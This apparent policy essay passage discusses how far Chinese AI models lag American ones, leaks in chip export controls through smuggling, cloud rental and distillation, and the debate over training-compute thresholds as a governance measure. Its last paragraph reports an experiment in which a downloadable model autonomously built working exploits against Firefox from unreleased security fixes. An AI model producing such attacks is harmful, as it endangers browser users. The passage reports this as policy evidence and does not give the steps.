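Popular indexes probably understate how far Chinese models lag. Private tests and practical tasks put them further behind, perhaps by another four months or so. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* avoids relying on one fixed set of tests by dividing recent history into eras and using the benchmarks that defined the leading models in each. Even so, a gap of eight to ten months is small for a country with so much less hardware.

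Leaks in the controls account for more of what Chinese developers achieved. Figures based on where hardware ends up do not count chips in Malaysia as Chinese when a Chinese company rents them, so the true ratio must be lower than seven to one. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s. Somala and Bye's figures put Huawei's total output for the year at the equivalent of about 750,000 H100s. Smuggling added an unknown amount of computing power, and the American think tank CNAS (2025) was already warning that smuggling had eroded the US lead.

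The limits also came in stages. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, so models trained in 2023 and 2024 are poor evidence about the later rules. Chips last for years, so even a perfect limit would take time to have its full effect.

None of this means that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese companies could have bought far more of Nvidia's best chips, as far as their budgets allowed, and the model gap might have closed altogether, though no one can test this. There is better evidence that the controls reduced the quantity of computing than that they reduced the quality of models, because Huawei's output, the prices of scarce servers and developers' complaints all point to a real shortage.

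Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that three things had kept Chinese companies close to American ones: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November, which provides a partial test of how much they mattered. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, the three routes were probably important. But because they are closing together, a wider gap will not show how much of the earlier success depended on chips and how much on distillation from American models.

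### Computing power as a proxy

Researchers were arguing about computing power as a proxy before most of this evidence existed. They meant the total computing used to train a model, as in the European Union's AI Act, not the speed of a chip.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relation between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods often allow small recent models to outperform much larger, older ones. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. Hooker concluded that training-compute thresholds were likely to miss the risks they were meant to catch.

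In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect measure but defended it as a first filter, because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it is related to what a model can do. A regulator would use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do.

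Neither side thinks that compute alone measures danger. They disagree about how much harm a model below the threshold can do before anyone examines it. V3 supports Hooker, since it was close to the frontier but used only a third of the EU's threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a strong correlation between training compute and benchmark scores, which supports Heim and Koessler but allows for exceptions like V3.

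Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers gain more from computing power used when a model runs, a threshold on training will cover a shrinking part of what makes the model capable. Parrack's argument of October 2026 partly supports keeping computing power as a measure, because the total may be a good guide to how much work a country's models can do, even if it is a poor guide to how capable its best model is.

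Chip limits are a less direct guide to a model's capability than the training-compute thresholds Heim and Koessler propose as a first filter. Chip limits also act as a first filter, in that they identify sales for officials to examine. But a regulator using Heim and Koessler's filter then has a model to test, while a licensing officer has only a chip and the customer's description of its plans, and cannot know what anyone will train.

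Some dangerous abilities also need very little hardware once a model exists. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a stricter limit on chips can no longer keep a government from getting this ability and can only reduce how many such attacks it can prepare at once.
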